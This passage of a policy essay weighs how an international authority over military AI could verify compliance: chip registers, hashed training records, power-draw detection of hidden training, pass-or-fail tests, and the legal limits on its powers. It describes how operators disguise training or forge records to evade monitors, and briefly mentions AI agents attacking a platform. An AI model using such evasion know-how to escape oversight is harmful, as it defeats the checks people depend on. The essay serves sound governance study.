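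Someone would also have to set the thresholds. Companies know their models best, but they can rewrite their own frameworks and they lose money if a model fails a test. A single government can act within hours, as the order to Anthropic showed, but other countries would not accept its decisions. A committee of states would be more legitimate but probably slower, and its leading members would be tempted to set each threshold just above what their own companies sell. Some tests would also be hard to share. For example, a good test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon contains nuclear secrets, so the states that hold those secrets could not show the test to the others.

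The EU's AI Act offers a partial answer by using computing power as a first filter and letting officials correct its mistakes. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also add smaller models and change the figure as technology improves. The general model in the example, at 9 × 10^24, would fall just below the figure, but the Commission could still add it. An international authority could work the same way, with the treaty fixing the skills to be tested and technical staff updating the tests. Staff would then have considerable power over which companies came under the authority.

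The list would cover few models but a great deal of civil use. Anthropic said that Fable 5 alone was available to hundreds of millions of people. As training methods improve, more developers can afford to build a model with any given skill, so a fixed capability threshold would cover more of the industry each year, while a fixed threshold of computing power would leave out increasingly capable models. If developers publish the weights of a model above the threshold, anyone who downloads them has a model within the authority's remit.

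Drafters could reduce the effect on civil users by applying the list to products rather than to the underlying model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and Mythos 5 went to fewer customers. An authority could control access to Mythos 5 and leave Fable 5 to civil regulators. This is probably the most precise way to set a limit by capability, because it would restrict the dangerous skill and let banks and hospitals keep the rest. But it depends on the safeguards working, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make them perfect. Each time someone found a way around them, the consumer product might have to move into the authority's remit until the company fixed the flaw. The authority would therefore have to keep testing the safeguards of civilian products, even if its treaty covered only weapons.

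## Could inspectors check for weapons work without seeing civil work?

Wherever the authority's remit ends, inspectors will have to check that the work outside it is what its owners say it is. In most data centres that work is civil, and an inspector who could read everything on the computers would see patients' records, banks' code and the methods that make one company's model better than another's. The managed access that chemical inspectors use would hide most of the evidence in a data centre, so researchers have looked for ways to check owners' claims without opening the files.

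Much of this research builds on a plan that Shavit set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model. Two larger studies followed in 2025. Baker, Kulp and colleagues analysed more than 20 ways of checking large-scale AI work in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Harack, Trager and colleagues examined which kinds of treaties states could verify in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

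Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet check rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. For rules on weapons that contain AI, they concluded that states could check compliance only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree after the same five years. An authority over military AI would probably need both kinds of check.

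### A register of chips

Inspectors need to know where chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. Shavit proposes starting at the factories, because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. An international group of governments would monitor production, track each chip to its buyer and record its serial number in a register of owners. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and ask to see them. An owner who did not want visitors could remove the server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral site.

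Checking who owns a chip and where it is intrudes very little on civil work, because the inspector learns nothing about what the chip computes. Some of these checks are already possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes too much labour to run continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection of data centres as "relatively established".

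Nobody has built an international register, however, and a new one would be incomplete from the start. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips when Shavit wrote, and governments may be unable to find some of them. Smugglers have since moved many more.

### Records that inspectors can test

A register might show that a company has 20,000 chips, but not what it trained on them. To let inspectors find out, Shavit proposes that each chip save traces of its work and that the developer keep a full record of every training run.

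The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer who hands over a hash today therefore commits itself to the file without showing it. The check would work like this:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding and saves a hash of it.
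2. The developer records the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model at intervals. It gives the inspectors only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, collect the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The developer brings the full record to a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster confirms that the record matches the hashes.
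5. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of the training. If it starts from one saved copy of the model and arrives at roughly the next one, the record is probably genuine.
6. A program checks the record against the treaty's rules and reports the result.

Repeating only short stretches of the training run saves computing, since repeating all of it would take as much as the original. Inspectors could learn how much computing the developer used, whether the data included code for attacking networks, and how the finished model scored on an agreed test. They would not see the developer's data, code or weights.

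Most of this is still a proposal. Researchers have tested the idea of repeating stretches of training, but others have fooled early versions with forged records. Shavit left a secure version as an open problem, and two years later Baker and colleagues still listed forgery detection as needing research. A simpler difficulty is that the same chips can also run climate models, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such work from AI training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from keeping records.

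### How many records to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. Suppose a country's developers have recorded 1,000 training runs, ten of which break the rules, and inspectors pick 100 at random. Each forbidden run has a 90% chance of escaping the check. The chance that all ten escape is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the inspectors have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If they check 300 runs, each forbidden run has a 70% chance of escaping, and the chance of finding at least one rises to about 97%.

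Checking a random sample of runs is more likely to catch a country that cheats often. If only one run in 1,000 is forbidden, inspectors who check 100 have a 10% chance of finding it, and those who check 300 have a 30% chance. A state that wants one secret weapons model would probably accept a 10% risk of being caught, and perhaps a 30% risk. These odds also depend on the run being in the records and the inspectors recognising it as forbidden.

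Shavit's plan makes large runs easier to catch by sampling chips instead of runs, because a large run uses thousands of chips and a trace from any one of them could expose it. He assumed a world with ten million advanced chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to check roughly 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector could check 1,000 a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

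Smaller runs leave traces on fewer chips, so inspectors must check more chips to find them. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, would take about 2.4 million checks a year, even if the chips were only as fast as an H100. At Shavit's rate, the authority would need more than 2,400 inspectors. Sampling can therefore keep inspections of frontier training fairly light, but it becomes a burden on ordinary businesses as the threshold falls.

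### Telling training from inference

A developer could also leave a training run out of its records. It might tell inspectors that its chips are only answering customers' questions while some of them train a new model. Several studies in 2026 tried to detect this from outside the chip, mainly by measuring electricity.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of other work, five seconds at a time. From these recordings, a program could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognisable mainly because the current dips when the chip regularly stops to update the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't include.

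The method still worked fairly well when Gargiulo and Kulp disguised the training. Against the hardest disguise, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but an extra rule raised it back to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chips' own counters, which need no extra equipment. Detection with these readings was about 98% accurate overall and 43% accurate against the hardest disguise. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could also falsify them.

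Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and trained a detector only on permitted work. Anything else sets off an alarm, so inspectors do not need to predict every way an operator might disguise forbidden work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator corrupts the original recording of permitted work, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

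Kimpson's measurements all come from one chip running a small model. A false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip. In a data centre with 10,000 chips that behaved the same way, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips before asking to see anything.

A single power meter for the whole building would be less trouble. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results together about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a day, it detected at least 87% of the best-disguised runs. That disguise meant small training runs needed about 1.9 to 3.7 times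 as much computing to get equally good results. These results come from simulations, because the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. The meter also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar rhythm would set it off.

Inspectors might also use a site's electricity consumption to estimate how much computing it did, since every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats as an open question how tightly meter readings can bound the total when the operator is trying to hide some of the computing.

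### A device that answers one question

Nuclear inspectors have long used equipment that gives a narrow answer. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons through the closed container. American and Russian laboratories later built prototypes that examined plutonium in a sealed box and showed only a green or a red light, because the full measurements would have revealed too much about how the warhead worked.

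The same paper warns that AI has no comparable physical measurement for harm. But a program can report only the result of a test, as the green and red lights do. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to check whether a model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. The developer puts its model on the trusted cluster, the inspectors add their test, and the cluster reports only "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues point out that such a short answer can reveal little secret information. The developer does not see the test either, because it may contain dangerous knowledge and the developer could train the model to pass it.

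This has been tried in practice, at least for commercial secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They inspected one another's code, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks regulators could use the approach at scale today.

Other proposals would apply the idea to research and internet traffic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that an AI system read a laboratory's code and documents and report only possible breaches, so that human inspectors never see the rest. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the system reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that passes between a data centre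 and the outside world. Inspectors could use them to check whether the work a company declared matches the traffic.

If a company fails a check, it will want to know why, and the inspectors will want to see more. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then move to closer investigations and more intrusive checks if needed. That is sensible, but it means that inspections stay narrow only while companies pass, and false alarms will open some civil work to inspection.

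### Searching users' sessions

False alarms matter most if the authority looks for weapons work in what people ask a model to do. Suppose the software company from the earlier example has a million user sessions in a week, 100 of them related to weapons. A filter checks every session and correctly classifies 99% of the weapons-related sessions and 99% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
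|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related sessions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The filter finds 99 of the 100 weapons sessions but also flags 1% of the innocent ones, which is about 10,000 sessions. Only about one flagged session in a hundred therefore involves weapons. The authority would have to let its staff read thousands of civil customers' conversations or ignore most of the flagged sessions.

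If a second filter were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would cut the innocent sessions to about 100 and keep 98 of the real ones. But the two filters would probably make many of the same mistakes, because a toxicologist may write much the same requests as a poisoner.

### Secure hardware

Every narrow check depends on equipment that both sides trust. One option is to use security features that chips already have. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved software, which could include the software that saves hashes. "Confidential computing" lets several parties run an agreed program on encrypted data, so that each sees the result but not the others' data. Nvidia and other chip designers sell or have announced versions of it.

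Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from a country such as the United States or China. Known security flaws support his caution. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student used a laptop to break the security of an Intel component in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

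Inspecting the chips would not solve the problem either. Harack and colleagues say nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They see more promise in separate devices attached to network cables or power supplies, because a simple device is easier for both sides to examine. A determined effort might produce some of these devices within several months, but Harack and colleagues say nobody yet knows how long installing them everywhere would take or what it would cost.

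Some designs go further and lock a chip so that it cannot run forbidden work, which would turn a check into a means of enforcement. If the authority could lock every advanced chip, it could also stop a hospital's computers, by mistake or under political pressure, even if its remit covered only weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | State of the method in late 2026 |
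|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns which chips, and where they are | Everything the chips compute | Some tracking and site visits; no international register |
| Training records, with samples repeated | How much computing a run used, and whether its data and model pass agreed tests | Data, code and weights | Mostly proposed; early versions accepted forged records |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else | What the model is learning or answering | Tested on single chips; simulated for whole data centres |
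| Pass-or-fail test | The answer to one agreed question | The model and the inspectors' test | Demonstrated for commercial secrets |
| Secure chips | Signed reports of what a chip ran | Whatever the agreed program does not report | On sale, but a major power could probably break them |

### Why purpose stays out of sight

These methods can show how much computing someone did and what kind, but they seldom show what it was for. Shavit wrote that there is "no easily-observable difference" between training a model to benefit society and training one for criminal misuse. Both use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

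Inspectors would learn even less from watching a model run. If a bank and an army both use the software company's model to look for flaws in a program, the current probe shows inference in both cases. Repeating a sample of the work would confirm that the model gave those answers to those requests. To tell whether a user meant to repair the program or attack it, an inspector would have to know who owned the network and what the user planned to do next.

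Training data can sometimes reveal a model's purpose. Inspectors would certainly question a collection of radar images of missile launchers, for example, and Baker and colleagues suggest that states could limit military models by restricting the use of weapons data. But they add that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military tasks, and their methods are for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Even 1,000 chips running at full speed for two months perform about 260,000 times as many operations as training the drone's targeting model required. To find that model, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Shavit considers ethically unacceptable.

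An army could also train a large civil model a little further on secret data. That extra training would reveal its military purpose, but it might be too small to detect.

Researchers have mostly dealt with this problem by choosing rules that a machine can test. Scher and Thiergart (2025) would have preferred to discuss limits on dangerous development in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but they used thresholds of computing power instead because they thought AI safety was too poorly understood for a more direct rule. Such thresholds are easier to check, but they don't take into account what the computing power is used for.

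Harack is more optimistic about checking purpose. He writes that a state could show that its civilian computers "are actually being used for civilian (not military) purposes". The trusted cluster could run a test for this without exposing anyone's secrets, but nobody has written one. A program can check whether a data set contains a particular file or whether a model scores above 80, but Baker and colleagues say that even policy aims simpler than civilian purpose are hard to turn into technical rules.

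The best evidence of a project's purpose often comes from the people working on it, since engineers on a weapons project may know what it is for. Baker and colleagues propose protecting and rewarding staff who report breaches, and having inspectors interview others. Both methods need little new technology and could start soon, but they depend on how many people know the project's purpose and how loyal those people are. Interviews could also expose the civil secrets that the technical methods are meant to protect, because an engineer who can explain what a project is for can usually explain how it works.

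### Classified sites

An authority over military AI would also have to inspect places where almost everything is secret. States have sometimes accepted this for nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and escorted each other's inspectors on visits. But those inspectors mostly counted missiles. An AI inspector would want to know what a computer was being used for, and that might be planning a military operation.

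Even a power sensor could reveal things an army wants to keep secret. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models, and even what users typed. Their own probe takes ten million readings a second, and they think a regulator would probably have to be on site continuously to guard it. A meter that reads the whole building's power twice a second would presumably reveal much less, but an inspector would still learn from it that a base was training a large model, which an army might regard as a secret.

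Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. They advise states not to put AI computers beside other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, so that inspectors can get to the computers without seeing the rest. They also want research on data centres built into containers. Inspectors would examine a container, and the army would then move it to an undisclosed location. Inspectors would still need proof that nobody had opened the container since, without learning where it was, and nobody has yet shown how to provide that.

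AI built into weapons is even harder to inspect. The software in a drone runs on a small chip that may be hundreds of miles from any inspector, and a technician can replace it soon after an inspection. Harack and colleagues think that technical limits and political sensitivity together make detailed rules for such devices extremely difficult to check. An authority limited to AI built into weapons would therefore have to inspect some of the hardest systems to check, even though they are the easiest to recognise as military.

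An authority might learn something about closed sites by subtraction. If the register listed a million advanced chips in a country and inspectors had confirmed that 900,000 were in civil data centres doing declared work, at most 100,000 registered chips could be doing secret work for the army. Inspectors could establish this upper limit without entering a base, but they would not learn what the secret work was for. Civilian companies would have to accept most of the inspections so that the armed forces could avoid them.

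## Can law keep the authority's powers from growing?

Inspectors who spend most of their time in civilian data centres will see much that is unrelated to weapons, and sooner or later a government will want them to act on it. A treaty can forbid them to do so, but whether the ban lasts depends on how judges interpret such treaties and on what member states do when they want an international body to do more than they first agreed to.

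### Powers that states give and powers that judges infer

A state may generally do whatever international law does not forbid, but an international organisation has only the powers its members have given it. Lawyers call this limit on organisations the principle of speciality. Under it, an authority with power to inspect data centres for weapons work could not fine a bank for using a biased lending program, even if the treaty contained no exception for banks.

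But no treaty lists everything a body has to do. In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the UN could claim compensation from a government responsible for harm to one of its agents. The UN Charter does not expressly let the UN claim on behalf of the victim or the victim's family, but in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the court decided that it could.

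They reasoned that the UN has to send people to dangerous places, where its agents need protection. An agent who had to rely on his own government for that protection would not be independent. The UN therefore had the power "by necessary implication", because the power was essential to its duties. Lawyers call this an implied power.

Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, found no implied power to bring the victims' claims. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations*, that implied powers "flow from a grant of expressed powers" and include only what is necessary to use the expressed powers.

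Suppose a treaty requires the AI authority to prevent weapons work and allows it to inspect registered data centres. The authority now wants electricity companies' records so it can look for unregistered data centres. Under the majority's test, which the Court has continued to apply, it could probably demand the records, because it can hardly prevent weapons work at secret sites without finding those sites. Under Hackworth's test it could not, because it doesn't need the records to inspect registered sites.

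The 1949 judges also said that an organisation's rights depend on its purposes as "specified or implied in its constituent documents and developed in practice". An organisation can therefore strengthen its claim to a power by using it for years with its members' acceptance.

### Who decides whether a body has gone too far

In 1956 the UN sent troops to the Middle East, and in 1960 it began a much larger operation in the Congo. The General Assembly set aside $100 million for the Congo operation for the first ten months of 1961. The Soviet Union, France and several other members refused to pay. Opponents of the charges argued that only the Security Council could decide on action to keep the peace, so the Assembly could not bill members for it.

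In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice concluded by nine votes to five that the costs of UN peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East were expenses of the organisation. The Charter gives the Security Council "primary" responsibility for peace, but the court held that this responsibility was not exclusive. It also presumed that an action is within the UN's powers if it appears appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes.

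The UN had no procedure for testing that presumption. The states that drafted the Charter had rejected proposals to give the International Court of Justice final authority to interpret it. As a result, the Court said, each part of the UN must "in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction".

This makes the statement of purpose one of the most important sentences in an AI treaty. If the authority's purpose were to reduce the dangers AI poses to peace, the presumption might cover an inquiry into the software used to make the fake recording that appeared before Slovakia's 2023 election. A narrower purpose, such as preventing the use of AI to design biological weapons, would give the staff much less discretion.

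### The World Health Organization's question

In 1996, the International Court of Justice kept a civilian agency within its field. The assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had asked the Court in 1993 whether using nuclear weapons in war would be illegal, given their effects on health and the environment. A UN agency may ask the Court only about matters within the scope of its activities. The United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) records that the judges found the question outside that scope and refused, by eleven votes to three, to answer it.

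The last of the 22 functions listed in the WHO's constitution is "generally to take all necessary action" to attain its objective, the highest possible level of health for everyone. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures to protect people. But those effects are the same whether an attack is legal or illegal, so the WHO can do its work without knowing which it is.

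The WHO's assembly had argued that doctors can do so little after a nuclear attack that prevention is the only remedy. The judges replied that the WHO may take only the preventive steps that fall within its functions. They quoted a 1927 ruling that the commission managing shipping on the Danube was an institution "with a special purpose" and had only the functions its statute gave it.

The judges also noted that states had given the UN responsibility for disarmament and the WHO responsibility for health. If an agency could take up the legality of any weapon that affected its objectives, they wrote, the idea of a specialised agency would become "virtually meaningless". The WHO's assembly had passed its resolution by the required majority, but this made no difference, because a correct vote cannot give a body a power that it lacks.

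On the same day, the Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly, whose remit includes disarmament. The limit on the WHO's remit affected who could ask the question, but it did not prevent the Court from considering the subject.

The ruling is a useful precedent for an authority confined to weapons, although it concerned a civil body that took up a military subject. Judges could apply the same reasoning to keep a weapons body out of civil matters, particularly if another agency already dealt with civil AI. But the WHO did not need an answer to its question to do its job. An AI authority could argue more convincingly that it has to examine civil models, because a bank's model may also be able to attack an enemy's networks.

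### A new power for the chemical weapons inspectors

Until June 2018, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who, according to UN News (2018). The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Security Council set up in 2015, had been naming culprits in Syria, but its mandate ended in November 2017 after Russia vetoed an extension. Seven months later, Britain and 30 other countries asked a special session of the OPCW's members to let the inspectorate's staff name culprits.

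McLeish's *Chemical weapons* records that the proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), tells the staff to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Elsewhere, the staff may help a member investigate an attack on its own territory if the member asks.

Russia's delegate expressed "categorical disagreement" (Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). He argued that naming a guilty state was part of taking coercive measures against it, and that only the Security Council may take such measures. Syria's ambassador said the decision had no basis in the convention (Al-Sabbagh (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*). Supporters relied on general articles that let the members decide any question within the convention's scope and act to promote its purpose.

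The new power let inspectors do more about a weapon already within their remit. It did not send them into any more ink factories, so it is weak evidence that a weapons body will spread into civil life. It is better evidence that members will vote to add powers when a body seems helpless. The Additional Protocol, which opened more of civil industry to nuclear inspectors after the discoveries in Iraq, is closer to what AI companies might fear, although each state could choose whether to accept it. American chip controls have also expanded since 2022 to cover more chips and more kinds of business, but one government could change those rules by itself.

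### Hidden antennas in Iraq

Governments can also use a body for purposes outside its remit without changing its treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM relied on experts and equipment from member governments. By the late 1990s its cameras monitored more than 300 Iraqi arms sites and research facilities, and from March 1996 it sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations.

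Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications, most of them unrelated to banned weapons. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in the "troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps. American officials kept the operation secret from UNSCOM's chairmen, partly because they did not want their access to depend on a multinational body.

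Gellman relied largely on anonymous officials. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi agents constantly took the stations apart and would have noticed anything strange. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly said that if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

The US government did confirm another eavesdropping operation, which UNSCOM's leaders knew about. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors carried commercial equipment that recorded coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States then interpreted the recordings. UNSCOM had good reason to listen, because these forces were helping to hide weapons from it, but they also protected Saddam. The Arms Control Association cites press reports that the information helped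 the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. An American official told CBS News that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to bring down the Iraqi government.

Iraq refused all inspections after the air strikes, and the Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years, so the spying reports were only one reason for the refusal, but they gave Iraq a much better excuse.

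Sensors on a data centre's power supply or network cables would give intelligence agencies a similar opportunity. A limit on the authority's remit binds the authority and its staff, but does little to restrain a government that supplies the sensors and hides something inside them.

### Bodies that stayed narrow

The WHO is the clearest case of a court keeping an international body to its field. Other bodies have stayed within their limits without a famous court case. Euratom's inspectors still have no right to follow nuclear material into a military establishment, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has gained no power over the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections for 13 years, which ended on schedule in 2001.

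These limits survived for different reasons. France and the other nuclear powers had strong reasons to protect the limits around their own weapons. In the WHO's case, another body was already responsible for disarmament, and the agency's failure to get its answer made nobody less safe. The missile inspectors had a task they could finish. By contrast, nuclear inspectors got wider access after missing a secret programme in Iraq, and chemical inspectors got a new power after repeated gas attacks in Syria. These cases are few and uneven, but they suggest that a limit is most at risk after a public failure that the body had no power to prevent.

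An AI authority would have some of these protections. The United States opposes a global AI regulator and would probably defend a limit that kept inspectors away from its companies' civil work. But the authority could not finish its task while developers keep training new models. An attack using a model that inspectors had no right to examine would also bring immediate demands to expand the authority's powers.

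### Closed lists and amendments

Drafters can list the authority's subjects and powers and state that it has no others. This prevents staff from adding new ones by interpretation. The list could also rule out implied powers, but the authority might then be unable to sue someone who stole its equipment. Drafters should certainly leave out a general entry like the last of the WHO's 22 functions. The judges did not let the WHO rely on that entry, but other judges might allow it.

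Closed lists are slow to change. The OPCW's members needed more than two years after the Salisbury poisoning to list Novichok agents, while AI models can cross a capability threshold within a month.

One compromise would let technical staff adjust a number within fixed limits. For example, each year they could lower a computing-power threshold to no less than a third of its previous level. That would keep up with the rate of progress Scher and colleagues cite. If methods improved sixfold each year instead, even the lowest threshold allowed would be eight times too high after three years. Companies would at least know how far the threshold could fall, and the members could vote on any larger cut.

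A treaty can also make amendments difficult, by requiring the support of far more than half the members. The 2018 vote shows how much depends on the exact rule. The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reports that the British proposal easily reached the two-thirds it needed. Abstentions did not count. Under other common rules, the same votes would have defeated it:

| Rule | Share or votes | Result |
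|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of those voting for or against | 82 of 106, or 77% | Passes |
| Two-thirds, with abstentions counted | 82 of 132, or 62% | Fails |
| Two-thirds of all 193 members | 42% | Fails |
| Majority of all members, with nobody against | 24 against | Fails |

The last rule governs amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Opponents of the new power said it required an amendment, which any one of them could have blocked, but supporters treated granting it as an ordinary decision under the existing text. Requiring a supermajority for amendments therefore gives little protection if an easier vote can grant the same power. Drafters could require the amendment procedure for every new function of the staff, but someone would have to judge which functions are new.

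A strict amendment rule also lets a state that is violating a treaty block changes that would help expose it. Had the convention's amendment rule applied, Syria could have stopped inspectors from getting the power to name it. A state with a secret AI weapons programme would have the same reason to vote against new inspection methods, and its vote alone could leave the authority with rules written for models that nobody uses any more.

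### Expiry dates, budgets and separate agencies

If a power has an expiry date, its supporters have to find the votes to keep it, which prevents an emergency measure from becoming permanent through inaction. Expiry dates also suit a technology that changes quickly, since members have to review the rules at fixed times. But a power can expire while it is still useful, as the Joint Investigative Mechanism's did, and a state that expects this may wait for it to happen. Expiry also need not be final, since the OPCW's members revived the Mechanism's main function elsewhere within months.

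Expiry dates would be safer if they applied only to the most intrusive powers. A right to examine models below the main threshold might end after three years, for example, while the register of chips stayed in force. If the whole authority expired every few years, experienced inspectors would leave and governments would delay cooperating as each expiry date approached.

Separate budgets are a weaker protection. They can stop officials from quietly spending money meant for weapons inspections on civil work. But in the 1962 case, the judges thought it "of no legal significance" whether the UN put a cost in its regular budget or a special account. A majority that wants new work can also usually pay for it. After the OPCW vote, opponents resisted funding the work of naming culprits. In October 2018 the budget won 27 votes in the 41-member Executive Council, one short of the two-thirds it needed.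 The full membership passed it the next month by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions, so opponents gained a few weeks. In an emergency, a separate budget could cause a similar delay while officials sought permission to move money.

Separate agencies are more useful. The judges in the WHO case relied partly on the fact that another body was responsible for disarmament. If a treaty made a civil agency responsible for product safety, privacy and medical AI, a court would have the same kind of reason to keep the weapons authority out of those subjects. But both agencies would have to deal with the same general-purpose models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about three days, and two agencies could easily take that long to decide which of them was responsible. They would need to agree in advance which one acts first.

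### Court review

A court can prevent the authority's members and staff from being the only judges of their own powers. The International Court of Justice would be poorly suited to this, because companies cannot bring cases there and its advisory opinions are not binding. France and the Soviet Union, for example, still refused to pay for UN peacekeepers after the court's 1962 opinion that the costs were UN expenses.

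The court can also be slow. The judges took about four months over the compensation question and seven over the UN's expenses, but nearly three years over the WHO's request. In a case that long, better training methods could make the disputed threshold of computing power useless before the judges ruled.

A treaty could create its own tribunal, let companies use it, and keep a judge on call for urgent cases. National courts sometimes act quickly. In March 2026 a Californian judge stopped the US government's measures against Anthropic about three weeks after the company was formally designated a supply-chain risk. But even three weeks would give a developer under inspection time to delete evidence. The treaty could therefore let inspectors seal a copy of the disputed records at once, and the judge would then decide whether they may open it. This would barely delay the start of an investigation,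 though it could still stall when inspectors most needed to read the files.

### Bans on sharing data

A ban on sharing data would forbid the authority's staff from passing what they learn to tax officials, police forces or a rival company's government. After the reports about UNSCOM, a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. It also recommended that monitoring serve only the Security Council's resolutions, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UN employees can leak secrets too, but they have less reason than loaned experts to report to a ministry at home.

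The members can also vote to share more information. The OPCW's 2018 decision requires its staff to preserve information and give it to a UN body that helps prosecute serious crimes in Syria. This is a good use of evidence about gas attacks, but inspectors gathered the information for a different purpose. An AI treaty could make its ban on such sharing harder to change than its other rules.

A strict ban would slow down warnings about dangers unrelated to weapons. An inspector looking for weapons work might discover that a hospital's model recommends fatal doses of a drug, or that criminals have stolen a company's weights. The treaty would need an exception for immediate danger, but it would have to be narrow, because almost any government can describe what it wants to know as urgent. Legal bans also can't stop someone from hiding an antenna in the inspection equipment, so both sides would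 have to examine it. Tests that report only "pass" or "fail" would leave less information to misuse.

### The dispute over limited world government

Advocates of world government disagreed in the 1940s and 1950s about whether any such limit could work. Grenville Clark, an American lawyer, thought the founders of the UN had not given it "adequate powers" to prevent war, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Grenville Clark*. In 1958 he and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, published *World Peace through World Law*, a detailed plan for revising the UN Charter. They wanted a world authority strong enough to prevent war but without power over humanity's other problems. They thought states might accept an authority this limited because peace was a common interest.

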